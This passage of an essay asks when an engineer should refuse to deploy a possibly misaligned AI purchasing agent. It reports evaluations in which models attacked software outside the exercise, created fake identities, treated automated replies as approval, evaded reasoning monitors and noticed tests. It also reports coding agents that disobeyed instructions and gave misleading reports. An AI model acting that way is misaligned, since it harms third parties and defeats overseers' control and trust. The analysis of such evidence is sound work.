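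A European hospital group that builds its own agent and puts it into service under its own name should be able to claim this documentation. If it buys a finished agent, the vendor who built it has the claim instead. In both cases the right belongs to an organisation, so an engineer has to get the documents through her employer.

The documents that the EU AI Act requires model providers to give their customers may not tell an engineer much about misalignment, which Annex XII does not mention. Annex XI does cover evaluation results and alignment work for models with systemic risk, but providers only have to give that information to regulators, on request. Providers of these models must also report serious incidents to regulators, but the Act does not require them to tell customers. The engineer's best argument for disclosure is the general requirement to explain a model's limitations. If a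 provider knows that its model tends to evade spending limits, that is surely a limitation for anyone building a purchasing agent.

### What each party can see

How much a provider discloses beyond the legal minimum depends largely on the company. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third and latest edition of an index that scores developers on their openness. According to Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the 13 companies averaged 41 points out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM's 95 was the highest score in any edition. Stanford University (2025) gives the average as 40 and notes that the criteria changed, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies published less. The scores can help an engineer guess how forthcoming a supplier will be, but they don't measure how its models behave, so a company could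 score well by thoroughly documenting a bad model.

Even an open provider would not know everything the engineer needs. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that each party in an AI supply chain typically sees and controls only the components it manages. In their example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot that he feels overwhelmed, a database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the result as a mental health crisis. His passing remark leads to a formal report, although each component may have worked as its maker intended.

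The table applies their argument to the purchasing agent.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, internal tests, complaints from many customers | The hospital's stock records and spending rules |
| Hospital engineer | Her instructions, the agent's actions, the orders that result | Training, unpublished tests, other customers' incidents |
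| Outside evaluator | Whatever version and records the provider shares | The finished agent at work in the hospital |
| Medical supplier | The orders it receives | Orders to its competitors and the hospital's signature limit |

Neumann and Singh find that audits of models often leave out the application, while audits of applications treat the model as a closed box. An application audit may show that something went wrong but not why. They base this on a short survey of the literature and don't measure how many faults either kind of audit misses. Still, the cause matters to an engineer who is thinking of refusing. If the agent splits orders, the cause may be the model, an instruction to "avoid delays", or both together. Before she blames the provider, she can change one component at a time, first rewriting the instruction and then trying another model. Open weights would let her examine the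 model itself, but she might still be unable to inspect other parts of the system.

### Reading the Astra result

In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a finding that would concern engineers planning to build on GPT-6 Astra. AISI had tested a pre-release version on difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block such activity, switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Within the simulation, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects.

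The hospital engineer can't apply the 29.2% to her 40,000 monthly tasks. The exercises were hard, earlier attempts at them had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Ordering gloves is much easier, and nobody would ask the agent to break into anything. Astra's reasoning also often included the possibility that its surroundings were simulated, which may have affected what it did. The rate also depended heavily on the instructions, even within AISI's tests. In counts OpenAI published at launch, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

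An incident during another AISI evaluation suggests that the problem also occurs outside simulations. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

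Given these results, the hospital engineer should write down what the agent may not do and find out how it behaves when it gets stuck, for instance when every approved supplier is out of stock. She should also check the approval step. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval. The hospital's agent might make the same mistake if the ordering system automatically acknowledges its request for a signature, so the system should block the order until a person signs. Switching the cyber classifiers back on would presumably not help, since they look for cyberattacks.

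OpenAI's workplace tests are less dramatic but closer to purchasing, and on them the two models change places.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed unsanctioned supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: unauthorised transaction, no confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| OpenAI: unauthorised transaction, with confirmation policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The confirmation policy tells the agent when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. OpenAI made these tests difficult, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so the 4.3% figure doesn't predict results for routine orders either. OpenAI also trained Astra to follow such a policy. Even so, an engineer choosing between these two models for a purchasing agent would have better reason to choose Astra, despite AISI's result, and to focus her testing on unauthorised purchases.

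### Reading a change in a risk rating

Anthropic's risk ratings are easy to misread. The company rated the risk from misalignment "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for its successor, Opus 5.5, so a customer comparing the two might conclude that the newer model is worse.

The dates suggest another explanation. Anthropic announced the change on 1 September, three weeks before it released Opus 5.5, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the new rating to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote only that its overall assessment "remains" low. The change therefore reflects what Anthropic had learned about its models in general, not a measured difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

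The rating also covers only catastrophic harm, so an agent could split a hospital's orders every day without affecting it. Anthropic sets out the argument for the rating in its *Risk Report* (2026), where it considers catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use than from its own internal use. This makes the rating even less informative about one hospital's purchasing. "Low" also doesn't correspond to any number of failures per task, so the engineer can't use the rating in her calculations.

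Outsiders have questioned how precise such ratings are. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary on the company, thezvi sums up METR's review as doubtful about the method but in agreement that the risk is low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively accepts the same rating for a later model but complains that such assessments are "a function of vibes". The change still gives the hospital engineer a reason to read the incident reports behind it and to be more cautious about any earlier approval that relied on Anthropic's general assurances, but it doesn't give her a reason to prefer Opus 5.

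### What her own tests can show

Published evidence can tell the engineer what to look for, but only tests of the finished agent can show what it does with the hospital's own orders. She faces a problem of numbers first. Suppose the agent fails on a share p of tasks, and the tests are independent of one another. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, she sets this chance at 5%:

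(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month still possible in 40,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 120 |
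| 10,000 | 0.03% | 12 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4 |

A hundred clean tests would still be compatible with 1,200 failures a month. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the engineer needs about 30,000 clean tests, and a single failure would raise the number needed to about 47,000. This is feasible for a purchasing agent, because the engineer could run it alongside the existing staff for about three weeks without placing its orders, and have a program check for split orders. It would be much harder for an agent that drafts ten-year contracts, because someone would have to judge every draft.

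An engineer needs far fewer tests to find a fault than to rule one out. In OpenAI's tests with the confirmation policy, Astra exceeded its authority 4.3% of the time. If her agent fails at that rate on tasks designed to tempt it to exceed its authority, about 70 tasks give her a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. She could sensibly begin with a few hundred such tasks and move on to the long parallel run only if the agent does well.

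The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real work. Thirty thousand variations on thirty order templates are not 30,000 independent tests, and they would miss a fault that appears only with a different template. The agent may also behave differently when it shows signs of recognising a test. In OpenAI's simulation of its own staff's coding work, Astra's reasoning showed such signs in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Apollo found them in 41.1% of its samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given those rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that finding little misbehaviour in its tests was not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment. The parallel run gives the agent fewer clues that it is being tested, because the stock levels and suppliers are real.

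An engineer might learn more by reading the agent's reasoning, the text many models generate before they act. A model's "monitorability" is how well monitoring can detect its misbehaviour from that text and from its actions. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than that of earlier models. In one evaluation, when researchers told Astra that its reasoning was being monitored, it sometimes wrote much less and occasionally evaded the monitor. OpenAI obtained most of these results by instructing or encouraging the model to avoid detection, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. But OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence in current monitoring if the trend continues.

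Customers may not see a model's full reasoning, and even Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's. The hospital engineer should therefore rely mainly on what the agent does. Order-splitting shows up in the purchasing records, but a slight, persistent preference for one supplier would be harder to detect because each order could look reasonable.

Her results also go out of date. OpenAI notes in its card that scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. By early December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model solved AISI's hardest hacking test in all 12 attempts. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter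 safeguards. If the hospital moves to a new version, the 30,000 clean tests describe a model it no longer uses. The engineer can save the tasks and rerun them, but she has to know that the model has changed.

### Suspicion, reasonable belief and knowledge

Stronger evidence about a model can justify stronger responses, and engineers who want to be believed need to be clear about how strong their evidence is. A dispute from November 2026 shows how easily people can confuse weak evidence with strong evidence. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes developers who accused Claude of secretly damaging their work, which Anthropic denied. One of them compared an image model that Claude had helped him build with a better one built with a Google model. The comparison gave him grounds for suspicion, but a bad design or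 a bug could also explain the difference.

According to Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company called Keeper, his staff told Claude to keep members' stated preferences about looks unless they hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Claude later told an engineer that skin tone would stay, but its helper agents then classed it as a protected trait and removed it. About 6.5% of members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

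If the logs are accurate, it is reasonable to believe that the agents disobeyed instructions and gave misleading reports, but the logs don't establish intentional sabotage. The same rule also deleted preferences about freckles, which Keeper's system does not track, so some of the deletions may have been ordinary tidying. The Google model that summarised the evidence was not a neutral investigator, because Kozloski had asked it to look for sabotage. Still, this is one of the few cases in which the people complaining had built on someone else's model, and it shows the value of complete logs.

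For the purchasing agent, the grades might look like this.

| Grade | What the engineer has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | A specific reason to look further | Two orders reach one supplier on the same morning, each just below the signature limit |
| Reasonable belief | Evidence that would persuade a careful colleague, though it could prove wrong | In tests, the agent splits 14 of 60 orders above the limit |
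| Knowledge | A repeatable result that excludes the main alternative explanations | The splitting survives new instructions, stops with a different model, and the provider reproduces it |

AISI's result is strong evidence about Astra in AISI's simulations, but only grounds for suspicion about the engineer's own agent. The change in Anthropic's rating is weaker grounds, because it identifies no behaviour she could look for in a purchasing agent. An engineer often needs the provider's help to know, in the strict sense, that a model is misaligned. If she could refuse only with such knowledge, the provider could prevent a refusal by not replying to her.

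### When the information is missing

An engineer with no particular suspicion of the model still has a good case for withholding approval if the provider has not published tests of unauthorised purchases, will not answer her questions, and may change the model without notice. Managers will take her signature to mean that someone competent has checked the agent, so signing would mislead them if she had been unable to check something important. Some professional codes forbid members to approve what they cannot verify. Refusing also puts pressure on the provider, which has little reason to answer customers who will sign anyway.

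There is also a good case against requiring complete information. No customer has it for a closed model, and with average transparency scores around 40, an engineer who insisted on it would refuse almost everything. Managers could not tell from her refusals which models are dangerous. She could also end up penalising developers for publishing bad results. OpenAI published a 4.3% rate of unauthorised transactions, while a competitor that had never run the test would have no such figure to publish. And the hospital already trusts many products whose inner workings its staff cannot inspect.

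Missing information seems to justify withholding approval only when it could change the decision and the hospital has no other way to get it or make it unnecessary. This test is enough to decide many cases, although it leaves open who has to prove what. The engineer does not need to know what the model read in pretraining if outside software limits every order for gloves and her own tests find no problems. But if managers want the model to order scarce drugs without a human check, she needs evidence of how it handles them. Without that evidence, she should withhold approval for drugs but could still approve the system for gloves.

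The engineer can reasonably insist on notice of changes for both, because notice is easy for the provider to give and her own tests can't reliably replace it. If the provider refuses, the hospital may be able to stay on a dated version of the model, and her approval can expire when that version is retired.

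## Whether refusal is the strongest option an engineer has

When the hospital engineer withholds her signature, she hopes it will move her managers more than a warning would. The case for expecting this rests on leverage:

1. She cannot repair the model's fault downstream.
2. Managers can ignore her warnings.
3. They cannot deploy the agent without her work or approval.
4. By withholding it, she therefore imposes a cost on them that no other option would.

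The claim about repair is often true, but it leaves out containment. The engineer would gain little by refusing to deploy an agent that orders gloves if external spending limits could make it acceptable. The claim is stronger for an agent that orders scarce drugs without a human check.

Managers can ignore warnings. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* describes two letters that staff at AI companies signed in early 2026. In one, nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 OpenAI employees opposed the Pentagon's use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. In the other, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to keep the company's AI out of classified work. Google signed a deal for classified work anyway, allowing "any lawful use". The hospital's managers are more likely to listen, because they don't want an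 agent that splits orders to avoid signatures, whereas Google wanted the contract its staff opposed. But they might still think the fault is too rare to justify a delay.

The weakest claim is that the hospital needs this particular engineer. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an investor argues that staff at AI laboratories hold unusual power because so few people can do their work. One technologist told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though he adds that the number has since grown. He writes that at ordinary software companies, thousands of people could perform most roles. The hospital engineer is more like the staff at those companies. A colleague or contractor could take over her instructions and connections to the ordering system, probably within weeks. Her approval is harder to replace only if the hospital's rules require a qualified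 person to sign and no other qualified person is willing. Her leverage therefore depends more on those rules than on her skill.

The conclusion is too strong even if all three claims are true. Public disclosure could harm the hospital far more than a late launch would. Managers may also accept the delay, wait for the engineer's successor and launch the same agent.

### The alternatives

The engineer has at least six other options, and some of them deal with the fault more directly.

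| Option | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change models | Removes the fault, if it comes from the model | The new model may have faults that nobody has measured |
| Narrow the scope | Keeps the agent to goods where mistakes are small and reversible | Managers may widen the scope later |
| Conditional approval | Secures a particular safeguard | Fails if managers know she will sign anyway |
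| Escalation | Reaches someone with authority over the launch | That person may agree with her manager |
| Disclosure | Warns regulators and other customers | May breach her duty of confidence, and she can't take it back |
| Resignation | Draws attention, if she explains it and people listen | She loses her access and her say |
| Refusal | Delays the launch and puts her reasons on record | Someone else may sign |

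The engineer's first options are changing models and narrowing the scope, because either could solve the problem without a dispute. Conditional approval and escalation work better if managers believe she would refuse. If they expect her to sign anyway, they have little reason to pay for an independent checker. Much of the value of refusal may therefore come from cases where she never has to refuse.

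The economist Albert Hirschman described a similar relationship in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"), and the possibility of exit gives complaints more weight. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Those who stay can also lose influence. Hirschman discussed officials in the Johnson administration who doubted the Vietnam War and stayed on as recognised dissenters, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount. An engineer who objects to every launch but always signs off could lose influence in the same way.

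Refusal combines parts of both. The engineer withdraws from one deployment but stays at the hospital, where, unlike someone who has resigned, she can explain the fault, examine a proposed remedy and approve the agent later.

The hospital can likewise complain to its provider or take its business elsewhere. If the customers who test most carefully leave without explanation, the provider loses the people best able to tell it what is wrong. A hospital that changes models would do more good if it also sent its former provider the test results.

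### If someone else will sign

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if the engineer refused. The philosopher Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) deals with two excuses that people often confuse. One is that someone else would do the work anyway, and the other is that one person's contribution is too small to matter. To test the second, Glover imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The following week, each bandit takes a single bean from every villager. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that contributing to a harm counts even when nobody could notice the contribution by itself.

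The other excuse is that someone else will do it anyway. In discussing this excuse, Glover considered side effects, such as the example a person sets for others. He also discussed a principle he named after Solzhenitsyn, that a person must not take part in certain evils even if they will happen regardless.

Replaceability can also count against refusing. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job researching them. If George declines, the job will go to a more zealous chemist. Williams thought it far from obvious that George should accept, but who would replace him still matters. In a comment on Ellen (2024), *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, a reader argues that anyone who turns down such a job in AI leaves it to someone less skilled and less concerned about safety.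 The reader adds that companies may find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than a worried member of the safety team.

Ellen replies that treating the choice as one person's decision is limiting. If career advisers stopped recommending these jobs, he argues, a whole community would learn that something was wrong, and he would rather see less talented people join the laboratories. Derek Parfit made the related argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act makes no difference alone. Suppose three hospital engineers could each approve the agent, and each signs because one of the others would otherwise. The hospital then gets a dangerous agent that none of them would defend.

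The excuse that a colleague would do the same is even weaker for a signature than for ordinary work. If she signs for an agent she believes is unfit, she misleads her managers, whatever a colleague would have done. That gives her a reason not to sign, but it doesn't show that patients will be better off if she refuses.

### How much a delay is worth

Whether they are better off depends largely on what happens after the delay. Suppose, as before, that misalignment spoils 1 task in 10,000, or 4 orders a month. If the engineer stays on the project, she installs a checker that shares the model's fault and catches half of them, so 2 harmful orders get through each month. If she refuses, the launch slips by two months, which prevents 4 harmful orders. But her successor, under pressure to make up the lost time, launches without a checker, and all 4 get through each month.

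The successor's version produces 2 more harmful orders a month than hers would have, so the gain of 4 is gone two months after the launch. In general, suppose s is the monthly number of harmful orders if she stays on the project, r is the number under her successor, and d is the delay in months. Her refusal prevents s × d harmful orders during the delay, then adds r − s each month after the launch. The gain is gone after s × d / (r − s) months, which here is 2 × 2 / (4 − 2) = 2.

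The refusal might also persuade the hospital to install the independent checker, which catches 90% of bad orders and lets through 0.4 a month. The table compares the totals.

| Months after the original launch date | She stays | She refuses; successor drops the checker | She refuses; hospital installs an independent checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 12 | 16 | 1.6 |
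| 12 | 24 | 40 | 4 |

If these are the only two results of refusing, and the good one has probability p, refusing leads to an expected 4p + 40(1 − p) harmful orders over a year. This is less than the 24 without a refusal only if p is above about 44%. But if her successor keeps her checker, the hospital would have 20 harmful orders over the year, four fewer than if she didn't refuse, even if her refusal persuaded nobody.

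Conditional approval could do almost as well as the best result of refusing, and the hospital would get its agent a month earlier. If the engineer says she will sign once the hospital has an independent checker, and managers install one within a month, 4.4 harmful orders get through in the year.

These calculations leave out the mistakes that purchasing staff make. If the staff who place orders by hand make more than 2 equally harmful mistakes a month, delay does not prevent any net harm, and a longer delay makes matters worse. An engineer who wants to argue from numbers should first find out the staff's error rate. She should also ask what happens to the approval form if she doesn't sign it, because the result depends more on what her successor does than on how long the delay lasts.

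### AI that writes code

AI may make engineers easier to replace. Lovely argues that researchers at leading laboratories are near the peak of their power, because they are working to automate their own jobs and would lose their leverage before everyone else. According to a November 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, AI could start to make these researchers obsolete as soon as 2027. Staff at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, told Steinhorn (2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*) that they were organising now for the same reason.

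Applied engineers could feel the effect earlier, because connecting a model to an ordering system is much more routine than designing a new model. If a coding agent can do the job in a few days, the hospital loses only a few days when the engineer refuses to write the code. She could also use the same tools to build the program that adds up daily orders, or to prepare several hundred test tasks, which would give her better evidence sooner.

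An engineer's approval is harder to replace than her coding, because managers want it from someone who can be held responsible. They could ask an AI system to review the agent instead, but a reviewer that runs on the same model may overlook the same fault. As coding becomes cheaper, the engineer's leverage will come more from her approval than from her labour. She will keep that leverage only as long as the hospital requires a person to approve the deployment.

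### Where the business goes

Refusal may also send work to someone with lower standards. The two best-known refusals by AI companies suggest this is a serious concern, although both companies were objecting to military uses rather than to building on a misaligned model.

After the staff protests described earlier, Google decided in 2018 not to continue its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage. Several employees also resigned, but the programme continued. According to Lovely, Palantir took over the contract, and Maven later became the channel through which the Pentagon used Anthropic's AI in classified settings. The refusal still affected Google's reputation in March 2026, when some Pentagon officials were reportedly reluctant to rely on the company because of it.

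Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic would not agree to mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 3 March the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply chain risk, which excluded its products from defence work. Anthropic kept its two limits, but other companies agreed to "any lawful use" in classified work, including Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to Lovely.

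Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different results under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled against the Pentagon. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in their defence work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

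The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing, which Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In a brief described by MeriTalk, 17 former national security officials warn that the ruling could discourage developers from setting safeguards at all. If they are right, a refusal that fails publicly could make later refusals less likely.

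The hospital could also end up with a worse product if its engineer rejects a model over published test results and managers then choose a competitor that has published none. She can reduce this risk by stating in her refusal what any replacement must do, such as completing her order-splitting tests without exceeding its authority.

### Customers who drop a model

The Pentagon's decision is also the clearest documented case here of a customer dropping a model partly because of how it behaves. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government submitted evidence that Claude would not answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic considered one possible operation a breach of its terms of use. This evidence persuaded the appeals court that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that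 the model might refuse to cooperate during active operations and cost lives.

Anthropic meant Claude to have limits, so its refusals were not misalignment in the sense used here. Still, the case shows that a customer can treat a model's behaviour as a reason to replace it, even when the model is among the most capable available. The Pentagon had many suppliers and a large budget, so a hospital group should expect less influence over its provider.

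Keeper, a dating company, is closer to the hospital in size and in the kind of fault it reported. Its staff complained that Claude's agents had deleted members' preferences, but only after the agents had done the work. Neither case involves an applied engineer who found a misaligned model and refused to deploy it. Such refusals may happen without becoming public, since a company that rejects a model during testing has little reason to announce it. Nobody can yet tell from cases like these how often refusals succeed.

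### What laboratory staff have achieved

There is more evidence about laboratory staff, most of whom acted over military contracts or the general pace of AI development. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried almost every alternative before he left. By his account, he thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned but might listen to a few people who were hard to replace. He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to one of Google's most senior scientists. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body. DeepMind's chief executive referred it to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received their assessment.

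After Google signed the Pentagon deal in April 2026, Turner quit without a new job, and the deal stood. His earlier efforts may have achieved more. He had recruited several colleagues to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic, and the Google signatures reportedly added to Pentagon officials' doubts about Google. He also thought a large group planning to resign would be easy to break up, because Google could offer a few members retention bonuses and leave the rest unsure whether anyone would quit.

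Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew a much larger response. Staff at several laboratories then pressed executives for a pause, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Other researchers voiced their fears in public, and members of Congress called for regulation. Four days after Coxon's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and the heads of other companies agreed. Coxon gave up his job and withheld only his own labour, but many colleagues already shared his concerns when he spoke. One wrote that he "took the group chat public". The escape of OpenAI's agents in July had also alarmed people inside the laboratories, so it is hard to tell how much difference his resignation made.

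David Robinson left OpenAI after more than three years, most recently as its safety transparency lead. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he criticised the company for fixing safety problems only as they emerged. He thought he should have stayed to fight for a change of approach but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. The article reports no change at OpenAI in response. An engineer who hopes to influence a company by leaving can't count on a reaction like the one Coxon received.

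Sofia Liguori's resignation from DeepMind had a more specific result. She left over military contracts that, in her view, lacked the necessary human oversight of decisions to kill. She also published her employment agreement, which barred staff for life from disparaging the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend those agreements, including ones already signed, but reports no change to the military contracts.

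Signing a letter usually requires less sacrifice than resigning, but it doesn't withhold any work. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of September 2026 was one of several calls for slower development around that time. AI companies made commitments in the same period, including a promise to bring in independent evaluators, but the letter, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. In November, Astral Codex Ten still listed holding companies to these commitments as a job for organised staff, who could demand a date by which evaluators would have the same access as employees.

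### Refusing together

DeepMind staff in Britain want their terms of employment to include the right to refuse. In May 2026 news outlets reported that they had voted to unionise, but a DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that no such vote had taken place. On 20 May the company declined to recognise the two unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). The talks disappointed staff, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that handles such disputes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

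Staff had not yet voted by 1 December. The union would represent 1,200 people according to Steinhorn, or about 1,000 according to Bot Mutiny. The organisers want staff to be able to decline certain projects on ethical grounds. DeepMind says the union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. So far the staff have not withheld any work or won a right to refuse it, and the campaign has mainly taken up their time. Their demand matters because meeting it would let someone refuse one project without resigning.

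Astral Codex Ten makes a broader case for organising, arguing that good AI researchers are so scarce that a company would negotiate if a dozen of its best threatened to leave, whatever the law required. In September, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which supports employees who want to organise. She urged those who remained in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October gave organisers another argument.

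The essay also addresses replaceability. Suppose OpenAI told its researchers to build a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic would otherwise build it first. Organised staff at OpenAI could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to strike if Anthropic tried. If both groups agreed, neither company could use the other as an excuse. The essay acknowledges that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the model. The legality of such an agreement is also uncertain.

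There are good reasons to doubt that staff have this much power. Although the Brookings article favours more influence for staff, it concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a model and that others will replace those who resign. Executives also control the enormous budgets that training requires. Collective action does not always protect the people who take part. Lovely notes that Google dismissed 50 employees in 2024 after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. Steinhorn cites figures showing that 3.7% of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to unions, compared with 10% in other industries. Liguori believes that laboratories could not withstand a strike, but she says that DeepMind staff are not close to one.

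Scarcity is the part of this argument that applies least to the hospital, because its engineer can't threaten to withhold knowledge that only 100 people have. She can still make herself harder to replace by talking to the two or three colleagues who are qualified to sign the form. If they agree not to approve the agent until someone has answered her evidence about order-splitting, managers can't get around her by asking one of them to sign. Managers could hire a contractor, but they would have to explain why none of their own engineers would sign. Hospital groups that buy together could go further and set the same test for every provider, so that a complaint about one model would have many customers behind it.

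## When refusing is justified

The hospital engineer may be able to delay the purchasing agent, especially if her colleagues also decline to sign, but she still has to decide whether she should. Refusing is permissible if nobody could fairly blame her for it, even if nobody could fairly blame her for signing either. It is obligatory if signing would be wrong. Refusing can also be wrong, such as when it leaves patients worse off or she has no good reason for it. Most philosophical writing about dissenting engineers concerns whistleblowing, a more drastic step, so its arguments need some adjustment before they apply to an engineer who only withholds her work or approval.

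### De George's conditions for going public

In 1981, the philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known conditions for going public about an unsafe product, in an article about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear collision. Lee quotes them in *DeGeorge's Conditions*. An engineer may go public if the harm is serious, she has told her superiors, and she has then exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors. She has a duty to go public only if she also has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

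TU Delft, a Dutch technical university, teaches a less strict version, in which the engineer uses as many internal procedures as is reasonable given the danger to others and herself. She also needs only good reason to believe that speaking out will probably prevent the harm without unreasonable sacrifice. This last condition protects the engineer. According to CIO Wiki, an online business reference, colleagues often treat whistleblowers badly, and nobody has to make a huge personal sacrifice for others, especially when it will probably fail.

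Withholding work is a smaller step than going public because it reveals no secrets, and managers can undo its effects by answering the objection or finding someone else to do the work. The conditions that justify it are therefore different.

| De George's condition | When an engineer only withholds her work or approval |
|---|---|
| The harm is serious | Still applies, but less serious harm is enough |
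| She has told her superiors | Always met, because a refusal includes reasons |
| She has exhausted internal channels | No longer applies, because refusal is itself an internal channel; she should still have proposed any lesser remedy that would work |
| She has documented evidence | Applies in part; how much she needs depends on who has to prove what |
| She has strong evidence of success | Matters for her work, but not for a signature that would mislead |

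If the hospital engineer had to go to the board before refusing, the agent might already be ordering supplies by the time the board next met.

Michael Davis argued in "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996) that De George's theory fits real whistleblowers badly. They often suffer far more than a duty to help strangers could demand, they seldom prevent the harm, and some speak only after it has happened. Davis proposed that an employee must speak out when she justifiably believes that her organisation is doing serious wrong and that her own work will contribute to it unless she speaks out. On his account, the purpose of speaking out is more to avoid complicity than to prevent harm. Defenders of De George have replied that Davis misreads both the theory and the cases he uses against it.

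### Complicity and outcomes

A person is complicit if she knowingly contributes to a wrong that someone else commits. So many aircraft took part in the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945 that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the fire, but Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), holds every crew member accountable because each intentionally did his part in a joint project. Lepora and Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree, which depends on how bad the wrong is, how much a person contributes, and how freely and knowingly she does so. They also think accepting some complicity can be right, as it may be for aid workers who feed refugees in camps run by killers.

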